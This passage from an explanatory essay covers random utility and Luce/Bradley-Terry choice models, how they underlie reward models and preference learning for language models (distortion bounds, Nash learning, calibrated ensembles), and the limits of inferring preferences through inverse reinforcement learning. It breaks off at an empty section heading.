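The simplest way to violate the inequalities is to choose an option more often after another is added to the menu. Suppose half of a shop's customers choose a laptop over a tablet, but 60% choose the laptop once the shop also offers a slower laptop at the same price. Then q for the laptop in the original menu is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Psychologists have often observed this asymmetric dominance effect, in which people choose an option more often when the menu includes a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than the other. McCausland,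 Davis-Stober and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, note that a survey of the evidence called the effect "highly robust".

Falmagne's theorem requires choice probabilities for every menu, which few datasets contain. A city may have data on how many people take the bus or train, but not on how many walk or drive. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2023), in *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives*, give a complete test for such data. The test includes the Block-Marschak inequalities that can be calculated from the data, along with new conditions on sums and differences of the same terms. Economists often combine walking and driving into a single option, "other", but this misses the new conditions.

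### Do people pass it?

McCausland, Davis-Stober and their co-authors ran an experiment in which 141 people chose among Tversky's five gambles, with the prizes updated to 2014 dollars. Each person chose six times from each of the 26 possible menus of two or more gambles. Another 40 choices among different gambles made it harder to remember earlier answers. Each person received $10 and played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

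For each person, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models predicted that person's choices. One model allowed only choice probabilities that fit a ranking distribution, and the other allowed any choice probabilities. For four people, the data favoured the unrestricted model by a factor of more than 50, which is strong evidence against a ranking distribution. The data favoured a ranking distribution for 115 people, but by a factor of less than three for 93 of them.

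This weak individual support partly reflects the method. Before seeing any data, the unrestricted model gave about a 6% chance to probabilities that fit a ranking distribution, so no amount of data could favour the restricted model by a factor of more than about 17, while evidence against it has no such limit. Together, the results strongly support the conclusion that most participants, though not all, chose as if they had a ranking distribution. The results may be less informative about shopping or voting, since all the options were simple gambles.

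In a later experiment with a much wider range of options, *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) surveyed 1,042 Canadian adults about 32 kinds of choice, including pizzas, paintings, flights and hotel rooms. Each kind had five options, and about 40 people saw each of its 26 menus. Nobody saw more than one menu of each kind, so memories of earlier answers could not explain the results. The evidence for a ranking distribution was slight for any single kind of choice but much stronger across all 32, even though the researchers designed some menus to produce decoy effects and similar anomalies.

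These results describe populations rather than individuals. A population's choice probabilities are averages of its members' probabilities, so if every member has a ranking distribution, the population has one too. But a population can have a ranking distribution even when some members don't, because their violations can disappear in the average. Averaging also makes some tests easier to pass. The triangle inequalities hold whenever all the choice probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and a mixed population's probabilities tend to be closer to 1/2 than one person's.

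Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, found that no probability distribution over rankings could explain the choices of either of two AI language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna's choices were further from fitting one. They also reanalysed a pilot experiment on choice overload, the idea that large menus can make people choose differently, which used 25 options including a default. Tests on random subsets of 12 options plus the default usually gave weaker evidence against a ranking distribution than a test on the full set, which suggests that experiments with fewer options can miss some violations.

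### Two distributions behind the same choices

Even choices that pass every test may not reveal how often a person has each ranking. Peter Fishburn gave the standard example in 1998. Suppose Mara has four options for the evening: visiting her mother (*a*), running (*b*), a documentary (*c*) and her series (*d*). Here are two possible distributions, each of which gives two rankings a probability of 1/2:

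| | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| Distribution 2 | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

Under both distributions, if a menu includes both the visit and the run, Mara chooses each half the time. If it includes only one of them, she always chooses that one. If it includes neither, she chooses the documentary and the series half the time each. The two distributions therefore produce the same choice probabilities from every menu, although they have no ranking in common.

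Turansick (2021) explains in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* that choices can show how often someone prefers *a* to *b* and how often she prefers *c* to *d*, but not how often she holds both preferences at once. In Distribution 1, Mara likes documentaries more on evenings when she puts her mother first, and in Distribution 2, on evenings when she puts running first. An analyst inferring her layers from these choices could not tell which preferences belong together. Asking her both questions on the same evening would help if her ranking stays the same that long.

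Turansick also proves that a distribution fails to be unique exactly when it includes two rankings that split the options into the same top group and bottom group but order both groups differently. The visit and the run form the top group in Fishburn's example. With three options, this cannot happen, because one group would contain only one option and so could not be ordered differently. If a ranking distribution produced the choices from every menu of S, R and V, those choices therefore determine the probabilities of Mara's three layers. With four or more options, a distribution that gives every ranking some probability is never unique.

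Allowing only some rankings can restore uniqueness. *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* (Chambers and Turansick, 2024) proves that a model which guarantees a unique distribution over rankings of *n* options can allow at most (*n* − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings. This limit is 50 of the 120 rankings for five options, but only 1,794 of the 362,880 for nine, or less than 0.5%.

The restriction is sometimes plausible. Suppose a customer's rankings of curries vary only with how much heat she feels like. We can order her rankings from the mildest mood to the hottest, and once she prefers the hotter of two curries, she prefers it in every hotter mood. This guarantees uniqueness, but allows at most 11 rankings of five curries. Mara's three rankings satisfy a different condition. Each is a rotation of the same list, made by moving options from the front to the end, and Chambers and Turansick show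 that a set of rotations guarantees uniqueness for any number of options. Neither restriction guarantees that the unique answer is correct, so the analyst has to justify the restriction on other grounds.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that a distribution over preferences among lotteries is also unique if every preference in it satisfies expected utility theory. Lin explains the result by imagining an analyst who compares one lottery with many slightly different ones. How often people choose the original shows how their relative utilities for the prizes vary, and enough of these comparisons determine the whole distribution.

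People who give the usual answers to Allais's questions violate expected utility, but Lin proves that the distribution is still unique if their preferences follow a standard theory of disappointment. Under weighted expected utility, another theory that allows for Allais's pattern, uniqueness holds with three prizes but can fail with four. Both theories depart only modestly from expected utility, so it is hard to guess which such theories will preserve uniqueness.

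### Too many rankings

Ten options have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 rankings, and an unrestricted distribution needs a probability for each of them. Ten building projects can form 1,024 possible packages, and the number of rankings of those packages has more than 2,600 digits. An unrestricted distribution over rankings is therefore far less compact than a utility table.

Even testing the model is hard. Chang and her co-authors prove that finding the ranking distribution closest to a given set of choice probabilities is NP-hard. They also show how to avoid listing every ranking. Each ranking is a path that starts with the full set of options and removes the best remaining one at every step. Many rankings share steps, so their algorithms need only one number per possible step, or 5,120 for ten options. This cut the time for one analysis of the choice-overload data from 57 hours to 25 minutes.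 The number of possible steps still more than doubles with each new option, and their most efficient algorithm can handle about 35 options on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory.

Another approach is to assume a simple shape for the distribution. In a Mallows model, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, one central ranking is the most likely, and others become less likely the more they differ from it:

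probability of a ranking ∝ φᵈ

Here *d* is the number of pairs of options that the ranking orders differently from the central ranking, and φ is a number between 0 and 1. A small φ concentrates the probability near the central ranking, while φ = 1 makes all rankings equally likely. The model's only parameters are the central ranking and φ, however many options there are.

Suppose the central ranking is S, R, V and φ is 1/2. That ranking then has a probability of about 38%, and its reverse has a probability of about 5%. The series beats the run, and the run beats the visit, each with probability 2/3, as in Mara's case. But the series also beats the visit about 76% of the time, whereas Mara chooses it over the visit only a third of the time. A Mallows model can't reproduce her cycle, because the more likely order of any pair is always its order in the central ranking. A mixture of three Mallows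 models could reproduce it if each were centred on a different layer's ranking and had a small φ. This would also let her rankings vary a little while the same layer guides her choices.

A sparse model gives only a few rankings a nonzero probability, and those rankings can differ in any way. Mara's distribution is sparse because it uses three of the six possible rankings. *A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data* (Farias, Jagabathula and Shah, 2009) presents a method that leads to sparse models without the analyst having to choose the rankings. For a new selection of products, the method predicts the lowest revenue possible under any ranking distribution that fits the observed sales.

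Suppose we know only that Mara chooses the series over the run 2/3 of the time and the run over the visit 2/3 of the time. The triangle inequalities imply that she chooses the series over the visit at least 1/3 of the time, but she might always do so. If we earned a dollar whenever she did, the method would predict 33 cents. Only the even mixture of her three layers gives such a low figure. With less favourable data, the range may be just as wide and a cautious prediction may be far too low. As more data come in, fewer distributions fit them and the prediction improves.

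Farias and his co-authors tested the method on sales of small SUVs at dealerships in the American Midwest. They fitted it to part of the data, then predicted what share of customers would buy a car when offered other selections of vehicles. They compared it with two logit models, which calculate the probability of each purchase from scores for the products. One used a single set of scores, and the other mixed several sets to represent different kinds of customer. The new method was about 20% more accurate than either, however much data they used. The mixed logit model did worse relative to the simpler one when data were scarce, because it fitted accidental patterns in the sales.

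The result is good evidence that the method predicts well in one market, but it doesn't show that customers had the rankings the method used. Farias and his co-authors show that these are roughly the simplest rankings that can explain the data, and that the method uses more of them as the data grow. The true distribution may be much more varied, and Fishburn's example shows that very different rankings can predict the same sales.

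*Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that takes the choice probabilities for every menu of a fixed size and finds a distribution over rankings whose average error is arbitrarily close to the smallest possible. The number of steps grows polynomially with the number of options. The algorithm repeatedly searches for a single ranking that would expose a flaw in its current solution, so it never has to list all the rankings. Doing this search exactly is NP-hard, but an approximate answer is enough.

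The main obstacle is getting enough data. With 100 options, there are 161,700 menus of three and about 75 million menus of five, and few companies have reliable choice probabilities for all of them. Chierichetti and colleagues therefore also offer a faster method that works when some menus are missing but lacks the guarantee.

### Fluctuation without influence

Preferences vary, and a distribution over rankings fits that evidence better than a fixed ranking does, but the reason for the variation matters. Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question three times in a row and told them it was being repeated. If people's rankings change with their mood or circumstances, they should rarely change within a few seconds. Yet 71% of people gave different answers to the same question. Most of those who switched said they did so deliberately, often to spread their risk, and 29% of all participants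 paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide.

Someone who wants to spread her risk may have a stable preference for a mixture of two lotteries, which a ranking of the two can't express. Agranov and Ortoleva admit that their data do not rule out random utilities that change with every question, even when the questions are identical. But such rapid changes are hard to reconcile with people's own explanations or with their willingness to pay for a coin toss. How often a person chooses an option may therefore partly reflect how she likes to divide her choices.

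Layered preferences raise a similar problem. The model can reproduce how often Mara makes each choice, but only by using one layer's ranking on some evenings and another's on the rest. On a single evening, she may want to watch her series and also think she should visit her mother. The unwilling addict has a craving and wants to resist it at the same moment, so a distribution that alternates between the two states leaves out the conflict. The model also cannot represent a preferential gap, because every ranking in it is complete.

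The most important limitation is that the probabilities of the rankings cannot depend on the menu or on how the question is asked. Mara's ranking can vary from one evening to the next, but the distribution it is drawn from must stay the same. A decoy that makes an option more popular violates this assumption. So do preference reversals, because the model assumes that a person draws from the same distribution whether she is choosing between two bets or pricing them. An analyst could fit a separate distribution to each way of asking, but would then be unable to use Mara's answers to one question to predict her answers to another without specifying how the distributions are related.

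## Scores fitted to noisy comparisons

A full distribution over the rankings of ten options needs more than three million probabilities. The most widely used alternative needs only one score per option, as a table of utilities does, and a formula that turns the scores into choice probabilities. People usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher score, and they do so more reliably when the gap is larger.

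### From scores to choices

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from an assumption known as Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one option rather than another are the same whatever else is on the menu. If Ana picks coffee twice as often as tea when a café sells only those two, she also picks coffee twice as often as tea when it sells juice. If every option has some chance of being picked, the axiom holds exactly when each option *x* has a positive weight v(x) such that:

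P_A(x) = v(x) / (the sum of the weights of all options in menu A)

Suppose Ana's weights are 6 for coffee, 3 for tea and 1 for juice. She then chooses coffee 60% of the time from the full menu, and 6/9 = 2/3 of the time when the only options are coffee and tea.

An option's score, s(x), is the natural logarithm of its weight. For two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

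P(x over y) = σ(s(x) − s(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula to full rankings. The person picks her favourite from the whole menu, then her favourite from what remains, and so on. Ana ranks coffee first, tea second and juice third with probability 6/10 × 3/4 = 45%. Her scores therefore define a probability distribution over rankings, as well as a random utility model in which each option's utility is its score plus independent noise from a particular distribution.

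Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so ten options need only nine free numbers. Nine are enough because the model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply. If coffee beats tea at odds of 2 to 1 and tea beats juice at 3 to 1, coffee must beat juice at 6 to 1. The probabilities for nine suitable pairs therefore determine those for the other 36.

### Why the fit is easy

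To fit the model, an analyst looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the following sum over all comparisons:

Σ log(1 + e^(s(loser) − s(winner)))

A comparison adds little to the sum if the winner's score is much higher than the loser's, and a lot if it is much lower. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, note that this is the cross-entropy loss, which is standard in machine learning. It is also convex, or bowl-shaped, so a computer that repeatedly adjusts the scores to reduce it cannot get stuck above the minimum. If every option has beaten every other at least once, only one set of scores is best, apart from the arbitrary constant. With those scores, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number.

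The analyst can also calculate scores from features, for example by weighting a car's price and fuel economy. The model can then predict choices among cars that nobody has compared.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard objection to Luce's axiom concerns similar options. Suppose half of a town's commuters take the train and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that runs on the same route at the same times. Nobody cares about the colour, so the two buses should have equal shares. But the axiom keeps the odds between the train and the blue bus at 1 to 1, so each of the three options must get a third. The model therefore predicts that a third of the train's passengers will leave it for a bus that differs from the old one only in colour. In reality, the train would keep its half and the buses would get a quarter each.

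The model fails because it treats the noise in each option's score as independent. Whatever makes a commuter favour the red bus this morning, such as repairs on the railway, also makes her favour the blue one.

Mixed logit relaxes Luce's axiom by averaging the formula over different sets of scores, which can stand for different people or moods. If half the commuters give the train a much higher score than either bus, and the other half do the opposite, the average probability of choosing the train is about one half, and that of choosing each bus is about a quarter. The axiom still holds within each group but not for all the commuters together.

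Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate any well-behaved random utility model. Their proof lets the analyst add as many features as necessary, including squares and products of the original ones. Chang, Narita and Saito (2026) showed in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* that, for a fixed set of options, the number of features must be at least the number of options minus one. If it is, the approximation almost always works.

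Suppose a shop sells phones at $200, $400 and $600, and an analyst scores them using only price. A customer with a negative weight on price ranks the phones from cheapest to most expensive, and one with a positive weight ranks them the other way round. No weight puts the $400 phone first. Adding squared price as a second feature would let the model represent customers who prefer the $400 phone. A separate constant for each phone also helps, but Chang and colleagues prove that the model still cannot represent some mixtures of customers.

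They applied their result to four DVDs from a sales dataset, described by price per disc and number of helpful reviews. Mixed logit could not closely reproduce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. If the shop withdrew one particular DVD, the model without constants could predict at most 11% of all customers switching from it to one of the others, even if every customer would actually switch. In an invented market based on these limits, a retailer who trusted the model would drop a product bought by a quarter of customers, expecting them to buy something else, but they would leave without buying anything.

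Adding the squares and the product of the two features removed the error. But fitting the extra features takes more data, and a mixed logit that can approximate every ranking distribution also has the problem in Fishburn's example, where different distributions produce the same choices.

### What the fit does to Mara's cycle

Mara chooses the series over the run, the run over the visit, and the visit over the series, each 2/3 of the time. Suppose an analyst observes equally many choices for each pair. Each activity wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, so it wins half overall. Equal scores match these totals and the best fit is unique, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 1/2 for every pair.

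The fitted scores lose the whole pattern, and more data would not recover it. Someone who tossed a coin every evening would get the same scores. Plackett-Luce also gives each of the six rankings a probability of 1/6, although Mara has only three of them.

The result changes if the analyst asks about some pairs more often, even though Mara's preferences stay the same. Suppose he asks her to choose between the series and the run four times as often as between each of the other pairs. The series wins 60% of its comparisons, the visit 50% and the run 40%, and the fitted scores follow this order. The model predicts that Mara will choose the series over the visit about 56% of the time, but she does so 33% of the time.

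As with Mallows models, a mixture of three sets of scores, one for each layer, could reproduce her cycle, but a single set can't represent any cycle, however weak.

### Reward models

Developers of language models use the Bradley-Terry formula to train reward models. A neural network gives each response a score, and training minimises the same loss over all the annotators' comparisons. When they then train the language model on these scores, developers keep it close to its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular, simpler method that achieves the same goal without a separate reward model.

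Datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the network has to generalise from similar cases. Ge and colleagues studied how this can go wrong when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, as they are when developers train only a network's last layer. They prove that the best fit can score one response above another even if every annotator prefers the second. All responses share the same feature weights, so changing the weights to fit many comparisons better can reverse a unanimous judgement elsewhere. Earlier work found that this does not happen when each response has its own separately adjustable score.

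The comparisons also come from many people, and the standard method pools them without recording who made which. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. If developers draw the two responses in each pair independently, the fitted scores rank responses by their overall share of wins, which is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count. This ranking depends on which rivals each response faced, as Mara's scores did.

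### How pooling hides intensity

Gölz and colleagues ask whether a model trained this way at least gives its users high utility on average. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with a probability of σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. They then define:

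distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility achieved

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means users may get as little as half of what they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable, and a numerical version of their argument shows why. Let β be 4.6, so that a person picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Suppose that one special response is worth 1 to 19% of users and 0 to everyone else. Every other response is worth 0 to those 19% and 0.1 to everyone else. The special response then has an average utility of 0.19, and each of the others has about 0.08.

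The first group picks the special answer over any other 99% of the time. The second group picks the other answer, but only about 61% of the time, because the gap is only 0.1. Overall, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly among themselves, so a developer can't tell from the pooled comparisons which answer is special. With many answers, a developer who has to guess will almost certainly pick one with less than half the average utility of the best.

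The pooled data don't reveal the average utilities because choice probability follows an S-shaped curve as utility rises. One group's preference is ten times as strong as the other's, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%. A straight-line relationship would avoid this problem. Asking one person the same question many times would also help, because the developer could infer her utilities from how often she chose each option. But the developer may have only one answer from each user.

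The main alternative to a reward model in this research is Nash learning from human feedback. It estimates how often each response beats each other response and treats training as a game between two players. Each player chooses a distribution over responses, and the one whose response wins more often gets the higher payoff. The method trains the language model to follow an equilibrium of this game, which is a distribution that no other beats on average. Gölz and colleagues obtained these bounds, where "about" applies when β is large:

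| Method | Model can change freely | Model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with a reward model | At least about β, and at most in proportion to β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The exact figure for Nash learning is (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), and no method that uses one comparison per user can do better. At β = 4.6, this is about 2.35. The upper bound for standard training without the constraint is the square of the Nash learning figure, or about 5.5 at the same β.

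The exponential result needs a mismatch between the responses that people compare and those the model can produce. Suppose 96% of users get a utility of 1 from a detailed explanation, 0.22 from a short one and 0 from a limerick. The other 4% get 1 from the limerick and 0 from either explanation. Nearly all the comparisons involve the detailed explanation. The limerick beats it 4.9% of the time and the short explanation beats it 4.6% of the time, so the reward model scores the limerick higher than the short explanation. If the original language model almost never writes detailed explanations and has to stay close to its old behaviour, it will learn to write limericks. Their average utility is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for short explanations. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it uses the direct comparison between the limerick and the short explanation, which the short explanation wins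 about 70% of the time.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend standard training in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), where they analyse a version that clips extreme rewards. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth report in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) that this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β if both responses in every comparison come from the original model. The exponential loss therefore seems to result from how developers collect comparisons and to be largely avoidable, but the loss from hidden intensity remains.

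These bounds describe the worst-case population, and ordinary populations may lose much less. The definition also compares utilities between people by putting everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, which their choices alone cannot justify.

Nash learning needs 45 pairwise probabilities for ten responses, where a reward model needs nine scores. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out that the Nash equilibrium has to be a mixture when no response wins a majority against all the others. For Mara's cycle, the equilibrium gives each activity a third of the evenings. This is a reasonable way to divide a month, but a person who asks a medical question twice may not want two different answers. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps the pairwise probabilities, representing them as weighted arrows between responses, so it preserves cycles.

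### Asking how much better

Comparisons can fall short even without disagreement between users. Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal data cannot always identify the model that a single developer prefers. Their proof considers two models that differ on two prompts, where each model gives the better response to one prompt. Two developers could agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would supply identical comparisons but want different models, so a method that uses only the comparisons cannot identify the preferred model for both.

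The proof assumes that people make no errors. Whitfill and Slocum argue that errors would not reliably reveal the size of a preference either. The Bradley-Terry formula infers that size from how often people act against the preference, but nearly everyone would pick the better response whether the other contained an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice, so the formula would treat both improvements as equally large.

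One study compared standard DPO with a version that learns from how much people say they would pay for the better response. In a small test, annotators judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on these amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. The two methods favoured different models in 48 cases.

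The results for a full chatbot were more mixed. Both methods produced the preferred response about 51% of the time. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with higher stated payments, the score was 57% for training on payments and 53% for training on comparisons. On style, training on comparisons did better, by 67% to 56%. This pattern would be expected if payments direct training towards important cases, although weighting the test by payments favours the method trained on them. On Arena-Hard, a separate test against GPT-4, the win rates were 5.9% and 3.8%.

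Annotators took only 6–10% longer to state a payment than to make a plain comparison. In a simulation where a computer supplied exact magnitudes, 2,000 steps of training on them worked better than 14,000 steps of training on comparisons. But people can't supply exact magnitudes, because arbitrary anchors can shift the prices they name, and they give some features of an option extra weight when naming a price. Rating scales don't solve this problem, since a rating of five need not mean five times as much as a rating of one.

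Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by their standard deviation. This should remove much of the effect of an arbitrary starting point, because such anchors mostly shift a person's whole scale and leave the order of similar items intact. It also stops wealthy annotators from counting for more. But it makes every annotator's preferences equally strong on average, which erases real differences in how much annotators care about good answers. And it can't correct distortions that affect some responses more than others, as in a preference reversal. Payments seem useful for telling a medical error from a spelling mistake, but the evidence doesn't support treating a $6 improvement as exactly six times as valuable as a $1 improvement.

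### Keeping several reward functions

Another repair keeps the disagreement in the data instead of averaging it away. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues train a weighted ensemble of reward functions. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score one response higher have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. Three equally weighted functions, one for each of Mara's layers, would be perfectly calibrated to her choices.

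Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt. For an approximate one, a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the average squared error down to ε, whatever the size of the population. Halpern and colleagues build their ensembles one function at a time. They train the first to predict the annotators' shares, train each later one on the remaining errors, and then readjust the weights.

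They tested the method on four datasets with several judgements per comparison, three from human annotators and one from automated scores. Ensembles of two to four functions often had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. However, the benchmark was a single function that always predicts a 100% share for one response. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70/30 split, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well such a model would do.

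Each extra function needs another round of training. Developers also need several annotators for each comparison, and may have to train and run a separate language model for each function. They can then show users a range of answers or let them choose between models. But the functions may not correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures produce the same shares.

Calibration does not show how strong preferences are either. In the example with the special answer, each answer in a pair is chosen half the time, so a model that gives equal weight to two opposite rankings would be perfectly calibrated whichever answer was special.

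Some developers instead use ensembles to reduce errors in a single set of scores, by training several reward models on the same task and averaging them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the average approaches its limit at a rate of 1/√n for *n* models, so halving the distance to that limit takes about four times as many models. If the models share a bias, the limit has the same bias. Averaging would therefore reduce random training errors, but it would not recover a preference that none of the models captured because of pooling.

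One model can also represent disagreement by giving each response a range of scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this approach, called distributional preference learning. Comparisons alone may not determine both the average score and the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this problem by adding two coarse labels, which are much easier for annotators to give than an amount of money, and reports better results than earlier methods.

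Brodkey and colleagues instead use information about who is answering. Their method, a successor to Nash learning, takes a list of groups that may overlap, such as parents and people over 40, and lets the model's response depend on which groups a user belongs to. It achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once and needs only one comparison per person. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. How strongly people hold their preferences matters less in such a group because its members mostly agree.

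They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one comparison per person, generated from the ratings, and used other people's ratings to measure utility. On average, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, and 1.12 when coffee was served at random. Compared with random serving, ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everybody, raised average utility in the population but lowered it in several groups.

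These losses are far smaller than the worst-case bounds allow, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the responses a chatbot could give. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and a developer might not know which groups matter. The method requires each user's group memberships during both training and use, and small groups need more data. Other methods infer a hidden code for each person from their choices. Group membership would not separate Mara's layers, because her age, mother and job are the same on evenings when she wants to run and evenings when she wants to watch her series.

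## Latent variables inferred from behaviour

Something nobody can observe, such as how tired Mara is, may change from one evening to the next. A latent-variable model includes this hidden state. The analyst lists the states a person might be in and specifies how likely each choice is in each state, then uses Bayes' rule to infer from Mara's choices which state she is probably in.

Suppose Mara is either tired or resolved, and stays that way for a whole week. Before seeing her do anything, the analyst makes these assumptions:

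| State | Initial belief | Series | Run | Visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 60% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Resolved | 40% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

On Monday, Mara goes for a run. To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the initial probability of each state by the probability of a run in that state, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for tired and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for resolved. The probability that she is resolved is now 0.24/(0.24 + 0.06) = 80%. On Tuesday she runs again. With the updated probabilities, the products are 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for tired and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for resolved, so the probability that she is resolved rises to 96%. The probability that she runs on Wednesday is then 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 58%, compared with 30% at the start. A visit would have left the analyst's belief unchanged, because visits are equally likely in both states.

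These conclusions depend on the assumptions. If Mara's state changed at random every night, the analyst could learn nothing about Tuesday from Monday's run. The name of a state is also an assumption. If Mara runs when she is anxious, the same numbers describe an anxious week rather than a resolved one.

### Inferring goals from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding behaviour that earns a high reward. It looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, given an assumed decision rule. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early method in 2000 that assumed the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that researchers later assumed people choose noisily, taking better actions more often, according to the logit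 rule behind the Bradley-Terry model.

A reward function can be more useful than a record of what someone did. Suppose Mara always cycles to her mother's house along the river. A robot that copied her movements would be stuck if the path flooded, but one that inferred she wanted to reach the house could find another route.

Cognitive scientists call a similar method inverse planning, and use it to explain how people work out each other's goals. In a 2009 study, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asked which of several marked places it was heading for. A Bayesian model that assumed the figure took a roughly efficient route gave answers close to the participants' answers.

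Noise is a poor model of mistakes that people make repeatedly. Suppose going to bed is worth one point more to Mara than watching another episode. Under the logit rule, she would watch the episode 27% of the time, but the chance of her watching ten nights in a row would be about two in a million. An analyst who saw her do this would conclude that she preferred the episode, even if she regretted it every morning.

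Owain Evans and colleagues therefore treat the bias as another hidden variable and infer it together with the person's tastes. In one of their examples, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid the shop. The detour is evidence both that she finds doughnuts tempting and that she would rather not eat them. But the model can be used to infer only the biases its designers included.

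### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could infer a person's biases without assuming what they are. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and tries to recover both R and p.

Ambiguity about the scale of the reward is harmless, and some other ambiguity disappears when the observer watches the person in more environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a further ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. For example, if Mara always watches her series, all of these explanations fit:

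| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the option with the highest reward | 1 for the series, 0 for the others |
| Chooses the option with the lowest reward | −1 for the series, 0 for the others |
| Watches the series whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Gives in to the strongest temptation | Highest for visiting her mother |

The two explanations predict the same behaviour but call for different kinds of help. An assistant that accepted the top explanation would start the next episode, while one that accepted the bottom explanation might remind Mara to ring her mother. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice.

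When theories fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits Mara's behaviour is enough to generate it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. The top three explanations in the table are barely longer than this minimum. Each combines a description of the behaviour with a short instruction, such as "reward whatever she does".

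An accurate account of a person is probably longer than the empty explanations, because it has to say how strong each of her biases is, such as how much an arbitrary number affects what she would pay for chocolate and for wine. It also needs extra information, because her behaviour alone doesn't determine which part of the price is bias and which part is preference. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore favours the empty ones. It also does little to rule out a version of the accurate account in which the person has the opposite reward and pursues it backwards, because that version adds only two minus signs.

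It is easy to prove that any reward fits any behaviour, since we can always pair the reward with a planner that ignores rewards. The result about short programs holds if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the accurate account is longer, and support this with informal arguments. But even if they are wrong, simplicity would only slightly favour the accurate account over its mirror image.

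### Assumptions and evidence that could help

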